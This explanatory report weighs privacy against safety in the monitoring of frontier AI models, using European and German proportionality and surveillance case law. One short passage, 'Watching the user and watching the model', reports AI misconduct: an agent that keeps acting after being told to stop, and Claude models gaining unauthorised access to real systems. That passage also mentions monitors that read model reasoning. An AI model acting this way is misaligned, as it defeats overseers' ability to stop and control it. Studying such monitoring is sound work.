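# Proportionality tests for monitoring increasingly capable AI systems

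## What is a proportionality test, and what is monitored when a frontier model is deployed?

Companies that run the most capable AI models monitor how customers use them, chiefly to catch people who want help with computer intrusion, biological weapons or other serious harm. As the models get better at such tasks, the companies ask to see more. Since June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has by default stored business customers' inputs to its strongest models, and the models' outputs, for at least 30 days. Some of those customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept nothing. Anthropic's policy *Covered Models*, which applied to six models by November 2026, requires the stricter treatment once a model crosses "capability thresholds that warrant additional safeguards". Its competitor OpenAI announced two months later that it was testing a way to avoid such storage.

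Stored messages can contain medical files, legal advice and trade secrets, so closer monitoring intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Courts have long judged similar trade-offs, for instance when police tap telephones. In much of the world they use a proportionality test, a series of questions to decide whether an interference with a right (any act that limits it) is justified. Does the measure have a legitimate aim? Does it help to achieve that aim? Would something less intrusive work as well? Is the gain worth the harm? No court appears to have applied this test to the monitoring of a frontier AI model, so any conclusion about that practice is an inference from rulings on other matters.

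### The parts of the test

Mathews (2017), in *Proportionality Review in Administrative Law*, illustrates the test with a ban on trucks. A transport minister bars most heavy goods vehicles from highways during the day at weekends, and someone challenges the ban in court. The judges first look for a legitimate aim. Relieving congestion and preventing accidents are both part of a transport minister's job, and few measures fail this step. The judges then consider suitability, which requires the ban to contribute at least somewhat to safer or emptier roads, even if it is not the best possible policy.

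The third part, necessity, is harder to satisfy. If a ban on the busiest roads alone would achieve as much while harming the hauliers less, the wider ban is unlawful. If nothing milder works, the judges must still weigh what the public gains against what the hauliers lose. A ban that spared drivers a few minutes in traffic while food spoiled in depots could be suitable and necessary and still fail.

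EU law adds two conditions that come before these. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises EU institutions on privacy, sets out the full order in its guidelines for lawmakers (EDPS, 2019). First, a law that people can find and understand must provide for the measure. Second, the measure must respect the essence of the right, the core that no aim can justify taking away. The tests of aim, necessity and balancing follow, and the assessment stops if the measure fails at any step. The terms can mislead, because the EDPS treats suitability as part of necessity and often uses "proportionality" for the balancing alone.

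The German scholar Fritz Fleiner summed up the underlying idea in the rule that "the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons". Prussia's Supreme Administrative Court, set up in 1875, was holding the police to that standard within a few years. In 1886, Mathews recounts, it ruled that the police could not make a landowner remove a post at the edge of his property when a lamp after dark would protect passers-by. That year it also ruled that the police could not close a whole shop because its owner distributed brandy without a licence. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later built the modern multistep test out of this case law and has applied it to constitutional rights for more than half a century. The test is now a general principle of EU law, and courts in Canada, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom use it in at least some fields.

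Courts do not all apply the test equally strictly. Some judges skip a stage, defer to the government's view of the alternatives, or intervene only when a measure is manifestly excessive. Two courts can therefore ask the same four questions about the same measure and reach opposite results.

Researchers have already applied the proportionality test to frontier AI in one neighbouring field, risk evaluation. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) examines when an EU regulator may require a company to run a particular safety test on its model. The burden it considers falls mostly on the company, so its answer does not apply directly to users' privacy, but one finding is relevant to monitoring. The paper compares three ways of measuring whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The least burdensome gives the model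 a lot of help, so failure is informative but success proves little. The most burdensome uses many realistic cases. Each of the three can reach a level of effectiveness that neither of the others reaches at a lower burden, so all three count as necessary.

Something similar could happen with monitoring. The necessity test rules out a form of monitoring only if a milder form works as well. If each more intrusive form catches a few more criminals, the test rules out none of them, and the decision depends entirely on balancing. Either way, a court needs to know what the milder forms are.

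### What a frontier model is and how people reach it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write a letter, debug a program or summarise a contract. Many people use these models through a chat window. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets one piece of software communicate with another. A bank's own program, for example, can send text to the model through an API and use the reply. The text or image sent to the model is called a prompt, and what the model returns is called an output.

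A growing share of model use involves agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can use tools and interact with its environment, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. One instruction from a person may set off a long chain of exchanges that nobody reads as they happen.

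A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists such thresholds among the elements that twelve developers' policies share. A threshold depends on what a model could do for a malicious user, not on what any particular user has done, so when a model crosses one, the closer monitoring that follows can apply to every customer of that model, suspect or not. Risk depends on who has access and how well the safeguards work as well as on the model's ability, so it needs a separate scale, with four levels.

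### Seven monitoring steps

Deployment monitoring means using software or people to watch how a released model is used and what it does. It depends on the provider controlling the service, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where the developer can't see it. For models that stay on the provider's service, monitoring can be divided into seven steps, which cover both current practice and more intrusive possibilities.

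1. Usage counts without content. The provider knows how much an account uses the model but does not look at the text. OpenAI, in its documentation for API customers, separates customer content from "system data" such as account details, usage statistics and billing information. A sudden jump in traffic would show up in such data, though the reason for it would not.

2. Automated checks of each exchange, with nothing kept. Software examines a prompt and its output, and the provider stores neither afterwards. Under zero data retention, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it, the company's existing safety systems assess every interaction separately. If a check finds signs of misuse it can raise a flag, an automated signal that an exchange or a pattern of exchanges may be misuse.

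3. Automated analysis across exchanges, with the content in the customer's storage or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which the company previewed in August 2026, looks for patterns in related exchanges and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's staff cannot read the text behind it.

4. Retention by the provider for a fixed period, with automated review. This is Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A single variation may look unremarkable, and the attack becomes visible only when software can compare many of them.

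5. Human review of flagged content. At Anthropic a small set of approved reviewers may open a stored conversation, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. A flag can also prolong storage well beyond 30 days: Anthropic keeps chats that its classifiers mark as violating its usage policy for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

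6. Verified identity linked to logs. The provider checks who its customers are and can attach a name to what they sent. Anthropic comes close with Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved partners may use. Approval presumably tells the company which organisation is behind the traffic, though not which employee. For agents, the companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity among its ten principles of risk management.

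7. Reports to authorities or direct state access. Providers must by law report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its software flags as such for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention. Direct access would go further and let an agency search stored exchanges itself, without requesting them case by case.

The order runs only roughly from least to most intrusive. In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) set out a framework for British security and police agencies that analyse data they already hold. They based it on the legal literature and on interviews and focus groups with 14 people, which they acknowledge is a small sample. In their account, intrusion depends on six factors: the datasets, the results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources.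 Differences in any of these could reverse the order of two neighbouring steps. For example, a reviewer who reads one flagged message and closes the file may well intrude less than software that searches a month of everybody's correspondence.

Providers also combine steps. Anthropic's policy for its covered models joins steps 4 and 5 and keeps the instant checks of step 2 running. An OpenAI customer with zero data retention is at step 2 for nearly everything and at step 7 for a flagged image. Janjeva and colleagues recommend tracking the cumulative intrusion when several automated systems feed into one another, which a court could miss if it looked only at the highest step in use.

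### Whose interests are at stake

Monitoring most obviously affects users, who may confide things to a model that they would not tell a colleague. A mistaken flag can lead to a stranger reading their conversation or to them losing their account. Consumers are already on a higher step of monitoring than many businesses, since Anthropic was storing conversations on its personal plans before the 2026 change.

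Prompts can also contain information about people other than the user. A doctor may ask for a summary of a patient's history, or a bank clerk may paste in a complaint. The people described did not choose the AI provider and may not know that a record exists.

Business customers have their own secrets and legal duties to others. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated firms found 30-day storage difficult to accept, partly because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They wanted their own staff to do any human review, so Anthropic designed a system, a form of step 3, that sends flags directly to the customer. This suits the firm, but its employees may be less happy with it, since their own company's security team could now read their flagged prompts.

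Developers have to pay for monitoring and keep the trust of the people they monitor. If a state orders them to monitor, they may also have rights against the state, and the EDPS includes the freedom to conduct a business among the interests that EU lawmakers must weigh. The public's interest favors monitoring, which is meant to protect people from cyberattacks and weapons. Users share some of that interest, because some misuse begins with stolen credentials, and monitoring a firm's traffic may alert it to the theft.

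### Watching the user and watching the model

Most of these steps are aimed at people who misuse a model, but providers also worry about what the model does on its own. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop, and Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes monitors of user interactions from monitors of the model itself, which may read the reasoning the model writes before it answers or examine its internal computations.

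The second kind also raises a privacy problem, even though software has no private life to protect, because an agent works on somebody's material. If it sorts a hospital's inbox, the record of its actions contains patients' names, and its written reasoning may repeat the contents of their letters. Checking whether the agent exceeded its instructions also requires access to those instructions, which are the user's prompts. How much a monitor exposes depends on what it records. It can record that an agent tried to open a blocked network connection without any of the surrounding text, but judging whether the agent should have sent a particular email usually requires reading the email.

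## How does the European Court of Human Rights test secret surveillance?

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on secret surveillance since the 1970s. It is separate from the EU's own court and has jurisdiction over the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Under Article 8(2), a state may interfere with these only if the interference is "in accordance with the law", pursues one of the listed aims, and is "necessary in a democratic society" for that aim. These conditions cover the same ground as the four-part proportionality test. In surveillance cases, however, the Court now combines them and spends more time on the rules governing a measure than on whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

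### The three conditions of Article 8(2)

To be in accordance with the law, a measure needs a basis in domestic law that people can find and whose effects they can foresee. Police can't be expected to warn a suspect about a wiretap, so foreseeability means something different for secret measures. The Court explained in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) that citizens must be able to learn from the law in what circumstances and on what conditions officials may use the power, and how much discretion those officials have.

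The list of legitimate aims is closed, but it includes national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of other people's rights, so governments seldom fail this requirement. The Court's registry notes in its guide *Terrorism Surveillance measures* (2025) that the Court "invariably" accepts the fight against terrorism as a legitimate aim. A law that required AI providers to watch for cyberattacks or attempts to build biological weapons would probably meet the requirement as easily.

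The requirement that surveillance be "necessary in a democratic society" has to cover suitability, the search for less intrusive means and balancing. In applying it, the Court grants national authorities a margin of appreciation (room to make their own judgment), which is wide in matters of national security. When applicants challenge a surveillance law as a whole rather than a particular wiretap, the Court also examines legality and necessity together, asking whether the law contains enough safeguards to keep surveillance to what is necessary. Judges can answer that by reading the statute and looking at how oversight works, without deciding whether the surveillance catches anybody.

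### From Klass to Szabó and Vissy

In Klass and Others v. Germany (1978), the Court warned that states could destroy democracy in the name of defending it, and it required adequate and effective guarantees against abuse of surveillance. It preferred that judges supervise the surveillance. It also noted that people can hardly challenge surveillance in court if they never learn about it, a problem that recurs in later cases.

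The Court standardised these guarantees as six minimum safeguards in Weber and Saravia v. Germany (2006). The law must state which offences can lead to interception, whose communications officials may intercept, and for how long. It must also regulate how officials examine, use and store the material, what precautions they take when passing it on, and when they must erase it. The case also dealt with bulk interception, in which an agency copies the traffic on a whole communications route and searches it afterwards, instead of tapping one suspect's line. The Court accepted that bulk interception did not in itself exceed a state's margin of appreciation.

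Roman Zakharov v. Russia (2015) concerned the interception of mobile telephone calls. The Court applied the six safeguards to national security surveillance too, and examined supervision, whether the authorities notify people afterwards, and remedies. According to the registry's guide, people who fall within the scope of a secret surveillance law and have no effective remedy in their own country can complain about the law's existence without showing that they were monitored.

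A few weeks later, in Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary (2016), a smaller panel of judges demanded "strict necessity". Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, see a contradiction between the two judgments. The Court gave Russia a wide margin in choosing its methods but required Hungary to show that mass surveillance was strictly necessary to protect national security. Both states lost, so the difference didn't decide either case, but it left open which standard the Court would apply to bulk interception in future.

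### Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom

The Court set out its test in a dispute that began in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American and British intelligence services collected internet traffic. Campaign groups, companies and individuals brought three applications because they believed British agencies had probably obtained their messages. A seven-judge Chamber found violations in 2018. The applicants in two of the cases asked for a rehearing, and the 17-judge Grand Chamber ruled in May 2021.

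Undersea cables carry internet traffic across the world on roughly 100,000 channels, called bearers. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, tapped a very small percentage of them. One of its systems compared the traffic with "simple selectors", such as the email address of a known target, and discarded whatever did not match. Another ran complex queries on even fewer bearers to build an index, and analysts could open only what was on the index. A government minister issued the warrants, which named no individual and set no limit on how many messages could be intercepted.

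The British government argued that no meaningful interference took place until the system selected a message for examination. The Court disagreed and divided bulk interception into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and the data about them (who contacted whom, when and from where), and stores them for a first period.
2. Software, for the most part, searches the stored material with selectors or queries.
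3. An analyst examines what the search has selected.
4. The agency keeps and uses the result, for instance in an intelligence report, and may share it with others.

Article 8 applies at all four stages, and the interference grows with each one. The Court did not regard the interference from interception as particularly significant where the agency discards the material at once. However, storing data about someone's private life is an interference even if the data are coded and only a few people with the right technology could interpret them. The need for safeguards is greatest at the last stage, when an analyst studies a particular person or reads what they wrote.

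This gradual view led the Court to split the margin of appreciation in two. States keep a wide margin in deciding whether to have bulk interception at all, but a narrower one in operating it. The Court did not insist on reasonable suspicion against each person, because bulk interception mostly serves to find unknown threats and not to investigate a known crime. It required "end-to-end safeguards" instead. The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, a body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. To check this, the Court examines whether domestic law clearly defines eight matters:

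1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which officials may intercept an individual's communications;
3. the procedure for authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for passing it to others;
6. the time limits on interception and storage, and the rules on erasure;
7. supervision by an independent authority with powers to deal with breaches;
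8. independent review after the event, again with powers to deal with breaches.

British law did well on several of these. A commissioner independent of the government inspected 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61% of those in force at the end of that year. Anyone who suspected surveillance could complain to a specialised tribunal, which could cancel a warrant and order the destruction of records. But a minister authorised the warrants, the applications did not have to state the categories of selectors, and selectors that pointed to an identifiable person did not need prior approval. The Court held that good oversight afterwards could not make up for these three gaps, and found a violation of Article 8. It also found a violation of Article 10, on freedom of expression, because the law protected journalists' confidential material too weakly.

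The Court did not require Britain to end bulk interception, which it called a method of "vital importance". It cited Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had studied a great deal of secret material and concluded that targeted interception, human sources and commercial cyber-defence products could not replace bulk interception, alone or together. Sweden lost a parallel case on the same day, on narrower grounds. *Mass surveillance* (2025), a joint factsheet by the Court's registry and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, lists those grounds: Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, no duty to consider privacy before sharing intelligence abroad, and no effective review after the event.

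### The four stages beside the seven monitoring steps

The Court's four stages are a natural comparison for AI model monitoring, which also moves from automated checks to storage, human reading and disclosure.

| Stage of bulk interception | Closest monitoring step | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Interception and first storage | Step 4, retention by the provider (step 2 if the provider keeps nothing) | The agency copies messages between other people, while the AI provider receives messages that users send to it |
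| Automated searching | Steps 2 and 3, and the automated review in step 4 | Some selectors belong to known targets, while AI providers look for signs of misuse in everyone's exchanges |
| Examination by an analyst | Step 5, human review of flagged content | The reviewer works for the provider or its customer, not for a state |
| Further storage, use and sharing | Step 7, and the longer storage of flagged chats | A provider can close an account, while a state can prosecute |

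On the Court's reasoning, an instant check that keeps no data (step 2) would be a slight interference. Storage for 30 days (step 4) would be a greater one, even if no employee ever opened the file. Step 3 is harder to classify. The Court's point about coded data suggests that encryption would not remove the interference, but it is presumably milder because the provider cannot read what it stores, whereas GCHQ could. No court has decided any of this for AI providers.

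Two steps have no corresponding stage. Usage counts (step 1) resemble data about communications. The Court was not persuaded that collecting such data is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, because in bulk it can reveal a person's movements and contacts. A count of requests to an AI model reveals far less. For verified identity (step 6), the nearest ruling is *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), which concerned a law requiring telephone companies to record the names, addresses and birth dates of people who buy prepaid SIM cards. The Court considered that interference limited, according to the joint factsheet, but the companies did not have to store what customers said on the phone. Once an AI provider can search its stored prompts by name, the better comparison is to the selectors tied to an individual in *Big Brother Watch*, which need a recorded justification and prior approval.

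The comparison with bulk interception is weakest on secrecy. GCHQ neither confirmed nor denied what it collected, and much of the Court's reasoning starts from the fact that people who don't know about surveillance can't defend themselves against it. AI providers announce their monitoring in their terms. Users can read them, keep confidential files away from the model, or choose another provider, so a court might ask for fewer substitutes for the users' own vigilance. (Whether Article 8 reaches a private company at all is a separate question.)

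Even so, announcing surveillance is not enough to make it lawful. A published code of practice in Britain made clear that bulk interception was taking place. The Court accepted that the law was accessible but still found a violation, because of the three gaps in how officials authorised warrants and selectors. People who know the general rule also can't tell whether anyone has opened their messages. A user who has read an AI provider's terms is in much the same position unless the provider tells them about each review. People whose details someone else pastes into a prompt may never have seen the terms.

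### Podchasov: blanket retention and decryption

Three years after *Big Brother Watch*, the Court was much stricter with a Russian law in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case about the messaging app Telegram. In 2017, Russia listed Telegram as an "internet communication organiser", which required it to store its users' communications (van ’t Schip and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024). Such companies had to keep data about communications for a year and the content for six months, according to Nexus Security's *The European Court of Human Rights highlights the significance of encryption*. The security service also ordered Telegram to hand over the information needed to decrypt the messages of six users. Those users had switched on end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can undo, and Telegram refused, saying that it could not comply without weakening the encryption for everyone.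 A Moscow court fined the company, and another ordered the app blocked.

The Court found a violation in *Podchasov v. Russia*. The judges were unanimous, according to the case page of Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in the proceedings. They objected to three things in combination: the storage of all internet communications of all users, the security services' direct access to them without adequate safeguards, and the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages. They held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications without sufficient safeguards "impairs the very essence" of the right to private life. The Court has since repeated this passage almost word for word in *Vorobyev and Others*, another Russian case.

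Duroy and Scheinin read *Podchasov* as the first judgment in which the Court clearly used the essence of Article 8 to decide a case without weighing benefits against harms. They also see a weakness in the phrase "without sufficient safeguards", which would allow a state to argue that the same general access would be lawful with better procedures.

The nearest AI equivalent is the extreme case of step 7, where an agency searches stored exchanges itself. If a state ordered providers to store every prompt and opened the archive to its security services, two of the three objections in *Podchasov* could apply directly. The third applies less well, because a model normally has to process a prompt in readable form, so prompts rarely have the protection of Telegram's secret chats. A provider that stores prompts for 30 days for its own safety checks, and gives no agency direct access, is very different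 from the Russian scheme.

The Court can scrutinize blanket storage closely even when private companies hold the data. Two days after *Podchasov*, in *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, it considered the retention of data on all users of telecommunication services. According to the registry's guide, the judgment means that such systematic retention calls for a correspondingly stricter assessment of the balance. The guide adds that general retention by service providers, with access by the authorities in individual cases, needs the same safeguards as secret surveillance, suitably adapted.

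### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 judgments in the registry's guide mostly confirm older law on targeted surveillance. In cases against Ukraine and Georgia, the Court again required national judges who approve covert measures to verify reasonable suspicion and to apply the necessity and proportionality tests themselves. Two rulings from February 2026 add to this law.

*Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026) concerned "integrity tests", in which undercover officers offer public employees an opportunity to misbehave, for example by taking a bribe, and may secretly film them. Hungary had extended the tests from the police and similar services to doctors and child protection staff, among others. A Council of Europe anti-corruption body had counted 8,830 tests over ten years, of which 137 (fewer than 2%) led to criminal or administrative proceedings. The Court accepted that such tests can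 work against corruption but held that the authorities must not use them indiscriminately and need intelligence suggesting that the employees they test may be corrupt. They must also give the supervising prosecutor supporting material, not just reasons for the test, so that the prosecutor can verify, for example, whether less restrictive means would achieve the aim.

In *Big Brother Watch*, by contrast, the Court let an agency search the messages of people it did not suspect of anything. The Court treated integrity tests more like the interception of communications in a criminal investigation, perhaps because officers deceive and film a particular person. If that explains the difference, automated checks of everyone's prompts would fall under the more permissive approach of *Big Brother Watch*, while a reviewer who opens one user's conversation would need a concrete reason, such as a flag.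 This is an inference, and the Court could draw the line elsewhere.

The Hungarian government also argued that the employees could have changed jobs. The Court replied that this option did not cancel the interference, although judges may weigh it against other factors. An AI provider that tells dissatisfied customers to go elsewhere would be making a similar argument.

Two weeks later, the Court decided *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), which concerned a rule that let Bulgaria's security agency place its officers in private organisations without revealing whom they worked for. The government stressed that these "agents on cover" used no recording equipment and were not legally a form of covert surveillance. The Court answered that the level of safeguards depends on how deeply a technique intrudes, not on its technical definition. It also considers how a system operates in practice, not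 just the rules on paper. Bulgaria had no time limit, no independent check and no duty to record why a deployment was proportionate, and the agency did not have to consider whether an officer would gain access to medical, journalistic or legally privileged material. The Court again unanimously found a violation, as Vassileva (2026) reports in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*. By this reasoning, a provider could not justify weaker safeguards by calling its monitoring a "safety check" if the check exposes as much as a search would.

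### Has a check of procedures replaced proportionality?

Duroy and Scheinin, a former UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, think the case law has a central flaw. They argue that a proper test begins with the essence of the right and with legality. It then measures both the harm to privacy and the benefit that surveillance has delivered, or that there are valid grounds to expect, and compares the two. The Court did not do this in *Big Brother Watch* or the Swedish case. The eight matters concern the content of the law, and a state that regulates all of them can largely certify for itself that its programme is necessary. Duroy and Scheinin searched both judgments for the word "proportionality" and found that wherever the Court uses it in its own assessment, it refers to what national authorities must do.

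Duroy and Scheinin also doubt the benefit that the Court took for granted. They argue that searching everyone's traffic can't be a useful way to find unknown terrorists, because terrorists are so rare among internet users. A British report from 2015 gives six short examples of successful bulk interception, but Duroy and Scheinin read at least four of them as cases where the agencies were following up an existing suspicion rather than discovering a new suspect. The examples are too heavily edited to settle the matter, but the Court could have asked for better evidence and did not. Duroy and Scheinin add that the Court trusts western European governments more than others, and that its approach rewards states for putting intrusive practices into law. Their example is France, which in 2023 passed a law for the Paris Olympics that allowed software to analyse footage from cameras in public places.

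Defenders of the Court's approach see it as a sensible division of labour between international judges and national oversight bodies. Duroy and Scheinin count Robert Spano, who presided over the Grand Chamber in *Big Brother Watch*, among these defenders. International judges are badly placed to decide whether an agency needs to intercept a particular cable, because they see little of the secret evidence. In *Big Brother Watch* they acknowledged that they had limited information about how interception operates. An independent national body can see the evidence, and the required procedures make it assess necessity and proportionality before the operation begins. The procedural requirements also have practical effects. Britain, Sweden, Hungary and Bulgaria all lost cases because their procedures were deficient, and a rule that someone must approve each search for a named person makes it harder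 for an official to look up a neighbour or a critic.

Both sides have a point, and they are partly discussing different failures. Procedures can stop an official from misusing a programme, but they can't show that the programme is worth having. A useless system with a careful commissioner and a good complaints tribunal would still expose millions of people to surveillance without any benefit. The Court touched on this question in *Big Brother Watch* by citing the Independent Reviewer's conclusion that no less intrusive measure would work, but it accepted that conclusion without testing it.

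The case for deference is also weaker outside intelligence work. AI providers have to keep some details of their detection methods secret, because attackers would use them to avoid being caught. But they could publish how many exchanges they flag, how many of those flags turn out to be real misuse, and how well a less intrusive form of monitoring performed on the same traffic. If a state ordered providers to monitor exchanges and someone challenged the order, judges could ask for those figures and weigh them, and would have less reason to review only the procedures.

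## How do European and German courts match the depth of intrusion to the gravity of the threat?

In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights largely left states to decide whether they needed bulk interception, and examined the safeguards around it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court have compared the intrusion with the threat more directly. Both have ruled that the authorities may use certain forms of surveillance only against certain dangers, and that careful procedures can't justify surveillance whose aim isn't important enough.

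These rulings have produced two graded scales. The EU scale mainly ranks aims, from fighting ordinary crime up to protecting national security. German courts also consider how strongly the facts indicate a particular danger.

### The EU scale begins with telephone records

The EU cases concern data retention laws, which require telephone and internet companies to store data about their customers' communications in case the authorities need them later. The data include the type, time, length and recipient of a communication (traffic data), where the device was (location data), and the customer's name and address (subscriber data), but not what people said or wrote. The EU judges treat storage by the company and access by the authorities as separate interferences. Either is serious if the data allow precise conclusions about someone's private life, as a full record of calls and movements does.

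The Data Retention Directive of 2006 made companies throughout the EU store all traffic and location data for between six months and two years, so that police could use them against serious crime. The Court of Justice struck it down in Digital Rights Ireland (2014). *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists several reasons the directive failed the necessity test. It covered everybody, including people with no connection to any crime and people whose communications fall under professional secrecy. It did not define which crimes were serious enough to justify access, or require anyone to approve access beforehand. It also gave no criteria for choosing a retention period between six months and two years.

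That left open whether a national law with better safeguards could still require blanket storage. In Tele2 Sverige and Watson (2016), which concerned Swedish and British laws, the Court ruled that it could not, at least for fighting crime. States could instead order targeted retention, with limits on the kinds of data, the means of communication, the people concerned and the period. Police could obtain the stored data only to fight serious crime and, except in urgent cases, only after a court or an independent body had approved the request. They also had to notify the people concerned once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation.

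Ministerio Fiscal (2018) extended the scale to less serious intrusions. Spanish police wanted to know who owned the SIM cards that someone had activated in a stolen phone. The Court held that access requires a serious crime only where the interference is serious. A name and address reveal little about a person's life, so the investigation of any criminal offence can justify access to them.

### A genuine and present or foreseeable threat

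In October 2020, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on French and Belgian data retention laws in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and others. It confirmed that states may not order general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. But it allowed this for the gravest threats, those to national security, when a state can show that the threat is serious and "genuine and present or foreseeable".

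The judges interpreted national security narrowly, as concerning activities that could destabilise the basic structures of a country or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. They distinguished these from the general risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones. The government must also show that the threat is real and either present or foreseeable, not merely possible.

The people whose data a retention law covers must normally have some connection to the danger it addresses, and under blanket retention almost none of them do. The CJEU reasoned that a sufficiently grave threat to national security can by itself supply that connection for all users. The retention order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and although the state may extend it if the threat persists, general retention must not become systematic. According to the operative part of the judgment, a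 court or an independent body whose decisions bind the government must be able to verify that such a threat exists and that the state observes the safeguards.

Two cases decided in 2022 tested this boundary. In the first, Graham Dwyer, who had received a life sentence for murder in Ireland in 2015, challenged the use of telephone data as evidence. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention* reported in April 2022 that the Court upheld the ban even for serious crime. The second, SpaceNet, concerned a German law requiring companies to store most traffic and location data for several weeks. This was much shorter than the annulled directive's six-month minimum, but the data could still reveal a great deal about people's lives, and the Court again allowed such storage only for national security.

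Both 2022 rulings also held that authorities may use data companies store for one aim to pursue a more important aim, but not a less important one. If a state has ordered general retention because of a terrorist threat, the police cannot use the same data to solve a murder.

### The 2024 ruling on IP addresses

The next La Quadrature du Net case concerned Hadopi, a French authority that pursues people who share copyrighted works online. Hadopi obtains the IP addresses of suspected infringers (the numbers that identify their internet connections) and asks internet companies for their names. It starts with warnings and can later refer a case for prosecution. The 2020 ruling had allowed general retention of IP addresses only to address serious crime or a serious threat, because the addresses can help show what a person does online.

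In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the CJEU, sitting as a full court, held that storing IP addresses is not always a serious interference. A state may require it even to fight ordinary crime, if the companies keep the addresses in "genuinely watertight separation" from other data, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's life. An authority can then obtain the name behind an address without prior approval. But repeated requests about the same person may gradually reveal more. Before that happens, a court or an independent body must review the next request, and it cannot leave the review to software.

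The following table draws on an annex in which Mildebrath and González Vidal list the requirements of the whole line of cases. "Quick freeze" means an order, issued once the authorities learn of a crime or threat, to preserve data that a company already holds.

| Form of retention or analysis | Aim that can justify it | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| General retention of traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Strictly necessary period; extendable if the threat persists | A court or independent body reviews the order, with binding effect |
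| Targeted retention of traffic and location data | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | Strictly necessary period; renewable | Prior approval of access; no rule on prior review of the retention itself |
| Quick freeze of traffic and location data | Serious crime, national security | A specified period | Judicial review of the order |
| General retention of IP addresses that could reveal private life in combination with other data | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | Strictly necessary period | Prior approval of access that could reveal private life |
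| General retention of IP addresses under watertight separation | Crime in general | Strictly necessary period | Regular review of the separation; prior approval only where access could reveal private life |
| General retention of names and other basic identity data | Crime in general | No limit required | No prior approval if access is not a serious interference |
| Automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data | The same kind of threat to national security as for general retention | Strictly necessary period | Binding review by a court or independent body; a person rechecks every hit |

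The case in the last row may be the nearest EU precedent for software that checks everyone's exchanges with an AI model, although it concerned data about communications and an order from the state. The 2020 ruling requires the search criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and not to rest on sensitive data alone. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, add that the ruling envisages criteria fixed in advance rather than criteria a model learns itself. The authority must publish general information about the analysis and notify anyone it singles out for closer examination.

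None of the time limits specifies a number of months, so national retention periods vary widely, up to six years in Italy for investigations of organised crime and terrorism. The available figures suggest that police seldom need data that old. When the European Commission evaluated the directive in 2011, around 90% of the data police requested was no more than six months old, and around 70% was no more than three months old. Some investigators still want longer periods for fraud and child sexual abuse, which often come to light late.

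The scale ranks aims by importance but does not measure how often retention helps to achieve them. The Court has not asked for such figures, and governments have struggled to provide any. A 2020 study for the Commission found that law enforcement bodies could not say reliably in how many cases the data had been decisive. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite one academic study from 2026, covering 11 member states between 2000 and 2019, which found that crime fell after a state introduced data retention. The fall took at least a year to appear, and apparently happened because people felt watched, not because police caught more offenders. This is some evidence that retention works, but deterring people by making them feel watched is also one of the harms that privacy law tries to limit.

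### German danger thresholds

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court holds that the more deeply a measure intrudes, the more important the endangered interest must be and the stronger the facts pointing to a danger must be. The Court developed this rule mainly in cases about the police and intelligence services.

A 2006 ruling dealt with dragnet searches. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police forces had collected records from universities, registration offices and other bodies, and searched them by computer for young men who matched a profile of terrorist "sleepers". The judges allowed such searches only where there was a concrete danger to an interest such as life or the security of the state, with facts suggesting, for example, that someone was preparing an attack. The general threat that had existed since September 2001 was not enough, despite the severity of the harm terrorists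 could do.

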